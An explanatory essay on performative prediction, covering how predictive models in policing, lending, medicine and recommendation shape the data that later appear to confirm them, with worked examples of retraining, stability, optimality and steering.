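# How Predictive Models Shape the Data That Later Validate Them

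## How a prediction can produce its own evidence

A predictive model uses what is known about a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, to estimate something not yet known about it. People usually test the model by comparing its predictions with what later happens. This works very well for eclipses, but less well when somebody acts on the prediction in the meantime. The action may change what happens or what gets recorded, so the comparison measures the effect of the action as well as the quality of the model. The causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts is called performativity. Confirming data are later observations that agree with a model partly because people acted on it. There can be a lot of confirming data for a useless or harmful model.

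*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary police force. A large city hires data scientists to send each precinct a daily forecast of "hotspots", the places where they expect the most crime. (Many American cities have adopted real systems of this type since 2011.) A software update then introduces a bug that nobody notices, and for a month the hotspots are essentially random.

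Three captains receive and believe these worthless forecasts. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots. They notice more offences, make more arrests and file more reports, so at the end of the month her hotspots show more crime than comparable areas, and her confidence in the system grows. Captain Rotation uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts fairly. Her officers take turns in the hotspots, but the number on patrol stays the same. Her hotspots show no more crime than other areas, and she begins to ask what has gone wrong. Captain Avoidance worries about stress among her officers and sends them away from the hotspots. Few officers are left there to register crime, so the forecasts fail in her precinct too.

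Captain Deployment has been acting on self-fulfilling predictions, which help make themselves come true, while Captain Avoidance has been acting on self-negating ones, which make themselves less likely to come true. A standard example of a self-negating prediction is a forecast of a wheat glut that persuades farmers to plant something else, so the glut never happens. Harel (2026) takes this example from the philosopher Roger Buck in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*.

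A hypothetical example of two cities extends King and Mertens's comparison slightly. In the first city, ordinary patrols record a crime on 20% of nights in every area, and the software marks hotspots at random. In the second, the software correctly marks areas where ordinary patrols record a crime on 40% of nights, compared with 20% elsewhere. In both cities, the software marks half the areas each night, doubling a patrol doubles the chance of a recorded crime, and halving a patrol halves that chance.

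| Captain | Patrols in hotspots | Random hotspots: nights with recorded crime, hotspots / elsewhere | Sound hotspots: nights with recorded crime, hotspots / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | doubled | 40% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Rotation | unchanged | 20% / 20% | 40% / 20% |
| Avoidance | halved | 10% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

Captain Deployment sees success in both cities. Captain Avoidance sees failure in both, so in the second she would scrap a system that works. King and Mertens fairly credit her with a useful warning that something is wrong, but on these figures she would get that warning whether or not the software worked. Only Captain Rotation can tell from her own hotspots whether the software works. But random hotspots under Captain Deployment produce the same records (40% against 20%) as sound hotspots under Captain Rotation, so an auditor who had only the crime figures could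 not tell the two cases apart.

The two standard statistical checks don't help either. One of them, discrimination, is how well a model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Under Captain Deployment, two-thirds of the nights with recorded crime fall in hotspots and four-sevenths of the nights without it fall outside them. A random pair is therefore in the right order with probability 8/21 and tied with probability 10/21. This gives an AUC of 13/21, or about 0.62, even though the software has no information about where crime will happen. The same software scores 0.50 under Captain Rotation and 0.40 under Captain Avoidance.

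Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When forecasts give a 30% chance of rain, for example, it should rain about 30% of the time. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 40% to every hotspot and 20% to everywhere else. In Captain Deployment's precinct, the random hotspots are then perfectly calibrated, while the sound ones, with crime on 80% of nights, look badly wrong, so a calibration check would favour the broken system.

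The auditor lacks the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same case under a different decision. For one of Captain Deployment's hotspots, that is what an ordinary patrol would have recorded there on the same night, but no ordinary patrol was there.

### The loop, step by step

The same sequence can occur wherever an organisation acts on a model's predictions and then judges the model by the results. Lending is a useful example because a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

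1. Prediction: a lender's model gives an applicant a high probability of default.
2. Trust: a loan officer, or an automatic rule, treats the score as good enough to use.
3. Decision: the lender grants the loan, but at a higher rate.
4. Outcome: the larger payments strain the borrower, who defaults.
5. Record: a database stores the default beside the score that foretold it.
6. Evaluation: an analyst compares scores with defaults and finds that they agree.
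7. Return: the lender relies on the model more heavily, or retrains it on the new defaults, or does both.

The second step need not have much to do with evidence. King and Mertens list reasons people treat a prediction as credible, including the forecaster's reputation, a rule that requires deference, other people's use of the forecast, and the lack of any alternative. Sometimes people supply a prediction simply because the process calls for one.

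King and Mertens distinguish two ways the loop can close at the seventh step. In a credibility loop, the model stays the same and people rely on it more. In an outcome loop, the affected data go back into the model and change its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 synthesis of research on performative prediction, adds that the effects may become visible only some time after deployment, the point at which people start using a model's predictions in real decisions. A test on historical data, run before anyone has acted on the model's predictions, would miss these effects.

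*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of an outcome loop in which a recommender system starts with an unbiased model of two groups of users. Each positive decision by the system raises the probability of a positive response by 20%, each negative decision lowers it by the same amount, and the model retrains on the responses. Its predictions drift away from the users' underlying interest until, after roughly 10,000 time steps, they settle about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. Yet they approximate the responses that the system observes, and a routine accuracy check would use only those responses. The simulation shows that retraining can make an initially unbiased model wrong about users' interests, but it doesn't show how large such errors are on real platforms, because the programmers chose the size of the effect.

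### Four routes to confirming data

Between the decision and the evaluation, there are four ways in which the data can come round to the model's side.

- The decision changes the outcome. Doctors predict that a comatose patient will do badly, withdraw life support for that reason, and the patient dies.
- The decision determines which cases anyone observes. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its mistaken refusals leave no trace.
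- The decision determines what goes into the record. Extra patrols log offences that would otherwise have passed unnoticed, although nobody in the area is behaving any differently.
- The prediction influences the human judgement that serves as the outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to excel marks the pupil's essay generously.

King and Mertens draw a coarser distinction. A prediction has substantive sensitivity when acting on it affects the thing predicted, and interpretive sensitivity when acting on it affects only how people measure or read that thing. The coma patient is a case of the first, and the patrols and the essay are cases of the second. King and Mertens count both as self-fulfilling. The sociologist Michael Biggs disagrees. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), he requires that reality come to match the belief, which excludes confirmation bias alone. The dispute matters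 to anyone auditing a model mainly because the two kinds need different remedies. A better measure can deal with the generous teacher, and King and Mertens suggest predicting the number of correct answers on a multiple-choice test, where the marker has little discretion. A better measure won't help the coma patient, because acting on the prediction changes the outcome itself.

A refused loan does not fit neatly under either heading. The applicant never gets the chance to repay or default, so the prediction of default is never tested and the case drops out of the model's record. *Closing the Loop* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes automated decision-making as a circuit and classifies feedback loops by the part of the circuit that the decision affects. A decision can affect who enters the process, a person's real characteristics, the observable features that stand in for those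 characteristics, the outcome, or the data used to train the next model. Refused loans are a case of the last kind, since an outcome enters the training data only after a positive decision. The loops through the person and through the outcome both belong to the first route above. The loop through observable features is different, because a decision can lower someone's credit score without making them any less likely to repay. This distorts the model's inputs before it distorts any check on its outputs.

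Pagan and colleagues also found that feedback can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it, so the existence of a loop does not tell us the direction of the error. Different routes can have opposing effects. If heavier patrols deter offenders but also record more of the offences that remain, deterrence lowers the crime figures, which counts against the forecast, while the extra recording raises them, which supports it. The figures show only the combined effect.

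### What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

The idea is much older than machine learning. Venn (1866), in *The Logic of Chance*, pointed out that publishing the Nautical Almanack has no effect on the planets, whereas publishing a forecast of human conduct gives the people concerned a new motive. He was thinking of self-negating predictions, and his example was Jonah, who announced the destruction of Nineveh, whereupon the city repented and survived. The economist Oskar Morgenstern later raised a similar difficulty, and a fixed-point theorem showed when a forecaster can escape it. The sociologist Merton (1948) named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton wrote that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right", and he called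 the result a "reign of error". In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper named the influence of predictions on predicted events the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which an oracle's prophecy helps to bring about the killing it foretells.

Merton's definition requires the original belief to be false, and the bank was in fact solvent when people began to doubt it. Later writers have mostly dropped this condition. Biggs objects that there may be no fact that makes the belief true or false. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. It is better to ask whether it would have dispersed peacefully if the police had held off. He therefore speaks of beliefs that are false or arbitrary. King and Mertens go further and allow a prediction to be self-fulfilling even if the outcome would have happened anyway.

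Harel partly keeps the requirement that the prediction be false at first. He calls a theory self-fulfilling only if an earlier prediction of a quantity failed and a later prediction of the same quantity succeeded because people believed it and acted on it. He defines it this way because scientists can look up whether an earlier prediction failed, but they cannot observe what would have happened had nobody believed the later one. This test is attractive for a model with a record from before its deployment. However, it would miss a lending model that was accurate from the start and went on to cause some of the defaults it predicted. Other things besides belief may also change between the two periods.

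King and Mertens set four conditions in their own definition. Someone must treat the prediction as credible, and someone must use it, whether by acting on it, publishing it, or merely forming an expectation. The system it concerns must be sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome must occur because of that sensitivity. A prediction that meets only the first three conditions is performative but may well defeat itself, as Captain Avoidance's did.

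They distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction, transformative and operative. In a transformative case, the outcome would not have occurred without the prediction. In an operative case, the prediction caused the outcome, but something else would have caused it otherwise, much as a careless bonfire can start a forest fire that lightning was about to start anyway. They separate both from predictions that only guarantee a result without causing it. For example, a teacher may be ready to mark a favoured pupil's essay generously, but the essay turns out to be so good that no generosity is needed.

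The distinction matters in the care of coma patients. When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, some of the patients who die would have died anyway, and their deaths are operative. Others might have recovered, and their deaths are transformative. The two kinds of death look identical in hospital records, and telling them apart would require knowing what would have happened if life support had continued.

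King and Mertens argue that intelligent people fail to notice this because they make the process mistake, which is to treat some feature of the world as independent of their own activity when they are influencing it. Captain Deployment makes it when she forecasts the crime rate like the weather, as if her own actions didn't affect it. She makes it again when she looks back over the month and treats the crime figures as independent grounds for trusting the next forecast.

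Dividing the work between analysts and managers makes such mistakes easier. King and Mertens quote advice from the *Harvard Business Review* to keep statisticians and software developers separate from the managers who use their results. Under that arrangement, the analyst can sincerely say that she only forecast the outcome, and the manager that he only prepared for it. Neither thinks they caused the outcome, so neither is in a good position to answer for it.

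A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if everyone involved understands its effect, although Biggs's definition requires at least some of them to wrongly believe that the prediction merely reflected the facts. The doctors in the coma case need not believe this. They know that withdrawing life support will end in death, and they do it to spare the patient a worse fate. King and Mertens still seem right to count the case as self-fulfilling, since the doctors can know how the patient died without knowing whether the prognosis was correct.

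### Why checking predictions against outcomes fails

People usually discover that a model is bad when its predictions turn out wrong. Captain Rotation's puzzlement at the end of the month, which King and Mertens call an error signal, prompts her to look for the fault. Self-fulfilling predictions produce errors without error signals. Even if the prediction was worthless or the decision harmful, the prediction came true, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

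Bayes's rule gives the point a precise form. An observation supports the hypothesis that a model is good over the hypothesis that it is bad only so far as the observation is more probable under the first than under the second:

P(outcome | good model) / P(outcome | bad model) > 1

When cases are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If each success is twice as likely under a good model, ten successes favour the good model by a factor of 1,024. But if doctors always withdraw life support after a poor result on a prognostic test, and death always follows, then patients with a poor result die whether the test was right or wrong. Each death has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a hundred deaths combined. King and Mertens point out that the absence of negative feedback here is simply an absence of feedback. These deaths therefore give doctors no reason to become more confident in the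 test.

The coma case is extreme, whereas Captain Deployment may still get a faint signal, because extra officers do not guarantee that there will be a crime to record. King and Mertens grant that the mechanism in her case is fairly plain, and one may feel that she should have known better. They worry about endeavours too complicated for anyone to see the mechanism, where the track record is the best check available. Machine learning has made these more common because it excels at finding patterns that predict outcomes without explaining them. Analysts who check each prediction against its outcome then seem diligent, and the more carefully they check, the more reassured they become. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom King and Mertens cite, noted this in credit scoring, where analysts mistake the feedback from their own scores for proof that the scores are precise.

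A self-fulfilling prediction comes true regardless of why people trusted it, so its success can seem to confirm any reason for trusting it, including prejudice. Merton's main example was white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work from employers facing strikes, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their opinion. Watching more strikes would only have strengthened that opinion. The evidence against it came from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers, in which Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared.

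Experimenters have produced the effect deliberately. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported a study at an American elementary school, known as Oak School, where they gave the children an intelligence test and told the teachers it could predict intellectual "blooming". They then named about 20% of the children, chosen at random, as likely to bloom. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more on the same test than the rest. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects, so the study is better evidence that teachers' expectations can matter than of how much they usually do. But a teacher who compared the list of names with the results, without knowing that the names had been drawn at random, would have had good reason to think the test could predict blooming.

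Belief in a medical treatment can similarly produce evidence that the treatment works. Biggs describes an operation for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, that at first was impressively successful at relieving pain. Surgeons then compared it with sham operations and found that the procedure itself was physically ineffective.

Both discoveries depended on a comparison group of cases decided at random or without the prediction or treatment in question, which made it possible to measure its effect. King and Mertens agree that controlled studies could expose self-fulfilling predictions, but they see these studies as difficult because people tend to want predictions quickly, for decisions that can't wait for a trial.

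## When a published prediction can still come true

A forecast that changes people's behaviour may prove wrong as a result. In the 1920s, many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") that economic theory and statistics could not do this alone, because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what businesses and consumers do, and therefore the outcome. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he believed, much as Venn had, that this difficulty affected predictions about social life in general.

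A forecast that affects the outcome can still be right, but the forecaster may have to publish a different number from the one she would have predicted in private. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, argued that a forecaster could in principle allow for the effect of publication when choosing the number.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses 0.4 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 56%. Publishing 56% would also be wrong, because she would then get 57.6%. But a forecast of about 57.1% comes true. It exceeds 50% by 7.1 points, so she loses 2.9 points from her original 60% and gets 57.1%.

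The general proof is short when there is only one number to predict. Let the forecast P and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(P) be the outcome when someone publishes P. We want a forecast for which R(P) = P, so consider the difference R(P) − P. When P is 0, the difference is positive or zero, because the outcome cannot be below 0. When P is 1, the difference is negative or zero, because the outcome cannot be above 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, the difference cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

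Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a puzzle about a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The task is to draw a line from the left side to the right side without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal, which is impossible. When there are several numbers to predict at once, such as the prices of different goods, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

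### What the 1954 theorem leaves open

The theorem needs continuity, and many real decisions are not continuous. Imagine a school that tutors every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that the pupils in question always graduate with tutoring and never without it. A prediction below 50% is then followed by graduation, and any other prediction by failure. No single prediction is right. (Votes come in whole numbers, so R isn't strictly continuous in an election either, but steps of one vote do little harm.)

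A forecaster may be unable to find the correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecaster. If the candidate's supporters react half as strongly as the pollster supposes, publishing 57.1% produces a vote of 58.6%, whereas the correct forecast is 58.3%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

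There may also be several correct forecasts. Merton's depositors made a rumour that their bank would fail come true, and they might also have made a forecast of calm come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a public prediction that people fully believe can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible.

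### A model that changes its own data

The 1954 papers dealt with a single public forecast. A lender's model makes thousands of predictions, each of which may affect one borrower, and it can rarely predict any borrower's outcome perfectly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, built a framework for such models. It centers on the distribution map D(θ), which takes a model's parameters θ (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions) and gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The map covers changes in people's features as well as their outcomes, so it can also describe loan applicants who alter their finances to get a better score.

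Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on a fixed distribution. In the new framework, each model has its own distribution. Perdomo and colleagues call a model's average loss on the data that it produces its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models, with each model evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively stable model is the best fit when all the models are evaluated on the data that the stable model's deployment produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

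The framework makes the strong assumptions that the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it and that nothing else changes the data. Borrowers whose debts accumulate from year to year don't fit these assumptions well. Later work, beginning with Brown and colleagues in 2022, lets the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. Each case has a feature x, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The model predicts that y will be 1 with probability

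1/2 + tx

where t is the parameter to choose. The true probability is

1/2 + (m + et)x

where m is the feature's own influence on the outcome, and e is the strength of the prediction's influence. With m = 0.1 and e = 0.3, for example, a case with x = +1 has a 60% chance of the outcome if the model ignores the feature (t = 0). If the model instead predicts 60%, the true chance rises to 63%.

The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Its average has two parts. One is the randomness of the coin itself, 1/4 − (m + et)², which is smaller when the outcome is closer to certain. The other is the square of the model's miscalibration, (m + et − t)². Adding them gives

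PR(t) = 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²

This is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e), which is 0.25 here. The best fit to data produced under t has parameter m + et, so a model is stable only when t = m + et, which gives t = m/(1 − e), or about 0.143.

| Model | t | Prediction when x = +1 | True rate when x = +1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Best fit before deployment | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
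| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, while the optimal model's predictions are too extreme. It predicts 75% where the outcome occurs 67.5% of the time. But the more extreme prediction also moves the outcome's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This reduces the expected error by 0.0102, while the miscalibration adds only 0.0056. Calibration and optimality could not conflict in the 1954 setting, because the forecast fully determined the outcome, so a forecast equal to its outcome had no error.

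### When retraining settles down

Few organisations know their distribution map, so most cannot calculate a stable model directly. Instead, they often retrain, which means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting a new model to them and deploying that. In the coin example, someone who starts with t = 0 and always fits the latest data perfectly will get 0.1, then 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, approaching the stable value of 0.143. Each round reduces the distance to the stable value to 30% of what it was. Retraining also works if the predictions are mildly self-negating. With e = −0.3, the sequence is 0.1, 0.07, 0.079, 0.0763 and so on, alternating above and below its limit of about 0.0769.

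Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down under three conditions.

- Sensitivity: moving the model's parameters by a distance d changes the distribution by at most εd. They measure the change by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- Smoothness: the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
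- Strong convexity: the loss, as a function of the parameters, curves upwards everywhere, so that its slope rises by at least γ per unit. It has one lowest point and no flat stretch around it.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.3, so this factor is 0.3, which is exactly the rate at which the sequence above converges. After five rounds, the distance is about 1/400 of its initial value.

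The proof of the theorem compares two models a distance d apart, each deployed in its own copy of the world. The resulting datasets differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, the slopes of the two average loss curves then differ by at most βεd at any point. At the lowest point of one curve, its slope is zero, so the other curve's slope there is at most βεd. That slope changes by at least γ per unit, so the other curve's lowest point is at most βεd/γ away. The retrained models sit at these two lowest points, so they are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the models that produced their data. If that factor is below 1, retraining always brings models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one model is left unchanged by retraining.

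Perdomo and colleagues found cases where retraining never converges if any one of the conditions fails. The easiest case to follow is the one without strong convexity. In it, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is yθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so unless y is 0, the best fit is at one end of the range. A positive θ produces a positive y, for which the best fit is −1. That produces a negative y, for which the best fit is +1, and the model keeps alternating between the two. The value 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. From any other start, the model alternates however weakly the outcome responds to it.

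Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can abruptly change the slope of the loss and move its lowest point a long way. And if the outcome is too sensitive to the forecast, it can shift at least as much as the forecast does each time the model is retrained. Suppose a quantity always turns out to be one more than its forecast. With squared error, γ/β and the sensitivity are both 1. Starting from 0, the retrained forecasts are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and none is ever right. In practice something would eventually stop the quantity rising, but we can't tell from the theorem what that would be.

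The school's 50% tutoring rule completely violates the sensitivity condition, because an arbitrarily small change in a prediction can reverse the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues analyse an equivalent case, in which retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal prediction in that case is exactly one half, although it never matches the outcome.

An organisation chooses its loss function, so it can check β and γ. Adding a penalty for large parameters, for instance, gives a convex loss the curvature it lacks. But ε depends on how people respond, which the organisation usually doesn't know. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still gets close to the stable model with high probability, but their proof requires ε to be below half of γ/β and each round to have enough fresh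 cases.

### Why the data cannot refute a stable model

Suppose an analyst inherits the stable coin model and wants to know whether a better one exists. She collects thousands of new cases and compares two models on them. The stable model has an average squared error of 0.230. The optimal model, with t = 0.25, has an error of 0.241 on the same cases, so she rejects it. If she had deployed it, its error would have been 0.225. Her comparison shows which model best fits the data produced under the current model, and at a stable point that must be the current model itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

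The same mistake can lead the analyst to replace a better model with a worse one. If the optimal model is already in use, she sees that it predicts 75% where 67.5% occurs, and recalibrates it to t = 0.175. On her existing data, this cuts the error from 0.225 to 0.219. But once she deploys the new version, the true rate falls to 65.25% and the error rises to 0.227. The model looks overconfident again, so she keeps recalibrating. Her data support each correction, but she ends up at the stable model, with an error of 0.230.

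Stability is thus simpler to test than optimality. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, an analyst can check stability by refitting one model to the data it produced. To certify that a model is optimal, she would have to compare it with every other model, judging each on the data its own deployment would produce. She lacks those data unless somebody has deployed the other models or she knows the distribution map well enough to simulate the data.

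Data collected at a stable point also don't show how much the model's predictions influence outcomes. In the coin example with m = 0.1 and e = 0.3, cases with x = +1 have the outcome 64.3% of the time when the stable model is in use. The rate would be the same in a world where the feature's own influence was 0.143 and predictions had no influence. No quantity of data collected under the stable model can distinguish these two worlds, but data collected under an earlier model can. When the model with t = 0.1 was in use, the rate was 63% in the first world and 64.3% in the second. An analyst who discards the records of earlier models as out of date loses the evidence she needs, although she can rely on those records only if nothing else changed in the meantime.

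### When retraining leads to the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, when the loss is strongly convex, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. This guarantees that the two are close when sensitivity is very low, but the bound can be loose. In the coin example, where the parameter ranges only from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.107.

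*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem with a strongly convex loss in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. In a simple numerical version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z always equals 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so retraining repeatedly from θ = 1 gives 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, approaching 0. The convergence theorem applies because the sensitivity, 0.75, is less than γ/β, which is 1.

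But the performative risk is θ²/2 − 0.75θ², or −0.25θ². With retraining, it rises from −0.25 to −0.14, −0.08 and −0.04, towards a maximum of 0. Each new model is worse than the last, even though it is the best possible fit to the latest data. In this family of problems, retraining leads to the worst model whenever the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Widening the range of θ can make the loss from ending up there arbitrarily large.

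The loss in this example equals half the squared error minus half of z², so it rewards large outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. Retraining treats z as fixed, so the reward for large outcomes does not affect the resulting model. If only squared error mattered, θ = 0 would be a perfect forecast in this example, since the outcome would also be 0. Miller and colleagues' construction therefore shows that retraining can be disastrous for someone with a stake in the outcome as well as in the forecast's accuracy, as lenders and schools have. It does not establish whether a stable model can also be about as inaccurate as possible.

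### Predictions that pass every test

A published prediction can still come true, as Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, which also removes the 1954 theorem's continuity assumption. The paper considers predictions that affect outcomes but not the features the model uses, and it holds them to a demanding standard called multicalibration. This requires predictions to match outcomes on average overall, within many groups of cases, and among cases that received the same prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, an equivalent standard is outcome indistinguishability. A model meets it if no test in a chosen collection can tell the real outcomes from coin tosses, each weighted by the model's predicted probability for that case.

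Perdomo proved that such predictors always exist and that an algorithm can find them efficiently, even when outcomes respond abruptly to predictions. The algorithm uses a learning procedure that makes predictions one at a time and keeps correcting them, so that its errors nearly cancel out on every test, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the prediction. Perdomo runs this procedure on real cases and stores the prediction rule from every round. For each new case, the final predictor picks one of the stored rules at random. Its bias on the tests shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

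The randomness is essential, as Perdomo's example shows. An event's probability is always 0.01 above the prediction if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no fixed prediction is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number. Half the time the event is 0.01 more likely than she predicted, and half the time it is 0.01 less likely. These errors cancel in a test that responds smoothly to the prediction, because such a test can hardly distinguish the two numbers. This answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 theorem did, but only for a forecaster who is willing to randomise and has many similar cases to learn from.

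Her predictions are also nearly useless. They are always about 50%, so their average squared error is about 0.25, which is practically the highest that any prediction could have in this example. If she had always predicted 0, the event would have happened 1% of the time and her error would have been 0.01. Always predicting 1 would have done equally well, because the event would then have happened 99% of the time. She could have had a twenty-fifth of the error by making the event either very rare or almost certain. (Squared error is indifferent between the two, which matters a good deal if the event is a pupil dropping out of school, and it gives a forecaster a reason to steer.)

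Perdomo also connected this result to retraining. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to a class of alternative models is stable with respect to that class, meaning that none of the alternatives does better on the data the predictor produces. Someone who examines those data could easily conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence. Stricter calibration checks won't correct this impression, since the 50% forecaster passes all the smooth checks.

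### Learning from a world the model has changed

The theory so far mostly concerns whole populations, but a real organisation learns from a sample and applies the results elsewhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when predictions change the sample, the wider population, or both. It derives upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. These limits become looser as a larger share of the sample responds to the predictions, so users can safely conclude less from the data that follow when a model has influenced more people.

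In Rodemann and colleagues' worst case, the sample and the population react in opposite ways. Suppose a company tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The test drivers trust the app and behave just as it predicts, so its predictions look excellent. After the release, the other drivers do the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues do not claim that this is likely, but a guarantee for someone who knows little about how people will respond has to cover it.

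Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. Job centres may use a model to predict who will remain unemployed for a long time and offer those people training, which, if it works, makes the prediction less likely to come true. In one sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) changed on at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. They treated these changes as responses to a model's predictions. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on the changed data would then have an error on the original population no more than 0.3 above its error in training. The response of that 3% accounted for 0.29 of this margin, and ordinary sampling error for the other 0.01. A forecaster who always predicts 50% has an error of about 0.69 on the same scale, which measures error by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

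In another sample, of 41,585 people, they simulated training between 1% and 50% of job seekers, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that training always led to a job. The guarantee became weaker as more people received training. Both exercises calculated a limit on the error but did not measure the error itself. The records contained no actual history of predictions, and a model may do much better than its guarantee. The job centre has good reason to accept a weaker guarantee if the training gets people into work.

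If an organisation has to keep retraining on the same sample while people respond to its predictions, Rodemann and colleagues recommend the model fitted before anyone responded, because their results give it the strongest guarantee for the wider population. The later data are still useful for estimating what share of people respond, and so how far the population is likely to shift once the model is used on it.

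## Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A forecaster can reduce her errors by learning more about what people are going to do, or by steering them, which means getting them to do something easier to predict. The forecaster in the last section, for example, could have cut her error to one twenty-fifth of its original size by making an event almost certain. An organisation that rewards only accuracy rewards both methods equally.

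Suppose two video platforms predict whether each visitor will click on a football video. Half of their visitors are football fans. With a neutral page layout, fans click 80% of the time and everyone else 20%. The first platform identifies the fans, predicts 80% for them and 20% for everyone else, and keeps the neutral layout. The second platform cannot tell who is a fan, so it tosses a coin for each visitor. If the coin lands heads, it predicts 80% and puts the video at the top of the page. If it lands tails, it predicts 20% and puts the video near the bottom. If placement affects clicks enough to make both of these predictions correct on average, both platforms have an average squared error of 0.16, perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.80.

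Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate learning from steering by splitting a model's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

R(φ, θ) is the average loss of model θ on data produced under an earlier model φ. The first term measures how well θ fits the existing data, and the term in brackets is the change in its loss once people respond to θ. If φ is the neutral layout, the first platform's error is 0.16 + 0 and the second's is 0.34 − 0.18. An accuracy report compiled after deployment gives only the total, which is 0.16 for both.

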